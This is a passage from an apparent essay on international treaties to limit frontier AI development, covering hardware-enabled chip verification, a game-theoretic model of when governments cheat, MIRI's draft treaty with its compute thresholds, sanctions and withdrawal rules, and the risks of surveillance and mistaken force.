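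Inspectors could establish fairly well how many chips a company has used, but much less reliably whether the resulting model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that tests can't yet certify a system as safe. A conditional treaty therefore depends on the institutes' judgment, and one lenient institute could become the weakest link.

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building much of the checking into the hardware. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would record what the chip did and prove it to others without an inspector watching. In a stricter version, the processor would also block forbidden computations.

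Rival governments would have to trust these processors, so Aarne and Petrie suggest designing them jointly and having several countries oversee the factories. Testers would also take apart about one in every thousand finished chips. This would give a 63% chance of finding at least one tampered chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance if there were just one. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a secret training project, which needs many chips, than at preventing the theft of a finished model, which may need only one.

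### The gain from cheating first

Aarne and Petrie also model when a government would break such an agreement. Two rival powers each get 1 while both comply. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and they race. The cheater doesn't gain by starting the race if

w × (1 − d) × p < 1

Here w is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to cheat would win. Faster detection brings p closer to one half, because the cheater has less time to build a lead.

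| Value of winning (w) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | Agreement is stable if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the first row reasonable. In the last row, even immediate detection wouldn't be enough, because the first to cheat would still have about an even chance of winning. Verification can remove the advantage of surprise, but it can't make a government that values dominance three times as much as an equal position content with equality.

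In the model, losing the race is no better than a catastrophe, which makes cheating look less attractive than it probably is. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the limit in the first row would drop from 74% to 61%.

If the chips only report violations, each side keeps plenty of unrestricted computing power and can respond quickly, but the agreement could collapse into an especially fast race. If the chips prevent violations, a government that secretly bypassed the controls could race ahead while its rival's chips stayed locked. Stricter controls could therefore make cheating more tempting by raising p.

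### Stopping outsiders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents and defends a stricter treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for training above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

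The draft also restricts research, because monitoring chips alone would work only for a while. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this kind of research, so governments would check on it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

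Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up with today's frontier within a couple of years. The draft therefore gives outsiders much less choice than a climate treaty would. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the means to make them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would allow only members to own chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. This threat is more credible than the trade penalties in climate policy because withholding dangerous equipment protects the members directly.

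If that failed, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would let members impose sanctions on a country or group trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on its facilities. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit harm to others and stop once the project ended. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition.

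Leaving would also be difficult. A member would have to give twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. If one country's departure can undo everyone else's restraint, it makes sense to disarm a member before it leaves. But a government that foresees this may be less willing to join.

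Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI against each other's critical infrastructure. They would then tell each other about major training runs and test verification methods together before accepting binding limits.

### Inspection, force and concentrated power

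Inspectors would see some of companies' and governments' most valuable secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty might expose sensitive information, and at first it would require people to have regular physical access to the chips. It would also reach far beyond the frontier companies, since 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Secure processors on the chips could eventually reduce the need for visits, but someone would still have to search for unregistered chips.

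Force is a more serious problem because inspectors make mistakes. Suppose one of 1,000 facilities is secretly building superintelligence, and inspectors have a 99% chance of recognizing it but also wrongly accuse 1% of the innocent facilities. They would accuse about ten innocent facilities for every guilty one. A mistaken military strike could start a war, whereas a mistaken fine would waste some money. The danger is greater in a weakest-link problem because members who fear that a single missed project could be fatal will want to act on weak evidence.

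Outsiders may also doubt that the rules apply equally to everyone. The draft gives authority to a council that begins with only the United States and China and acts by unanimous consent. The council approves surprise inspections, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. Each would have its own intelligence agencies watching the other and could threaten to leave. Smaller countries would have much less protection from the two countries policing them.

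Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people, if anyone managed to control it. This argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but for someone who doubts that companies can build it, the treaty would create surveillance powers to prevent a danger they don't expect.

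Another answer is to divide the power to stop AI development. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes that a central organization oversee most frontier computing power, while individual states keep their own ways to halt dangerous work. These would range from shared off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. They would also protect states against the central organization.

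Aarne and Petrie consider giving each major power a veto over the rules that the chips enforce. If the chips couldn't run advanced AI research without every power's approval, the most cautious power would decide how far development could go. Without such controls, the most reckless developer decides this under a common threshold. A veto would reverse the weakest-link problem, but any one power could use it to make demands of the others. If each of five powers had a 2% chance of blocking all progress for selfish reasons in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 10%. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the damage with basic rules that would still let people use existing AI during a dispute, though they expect these to be hard to build into the first chips.
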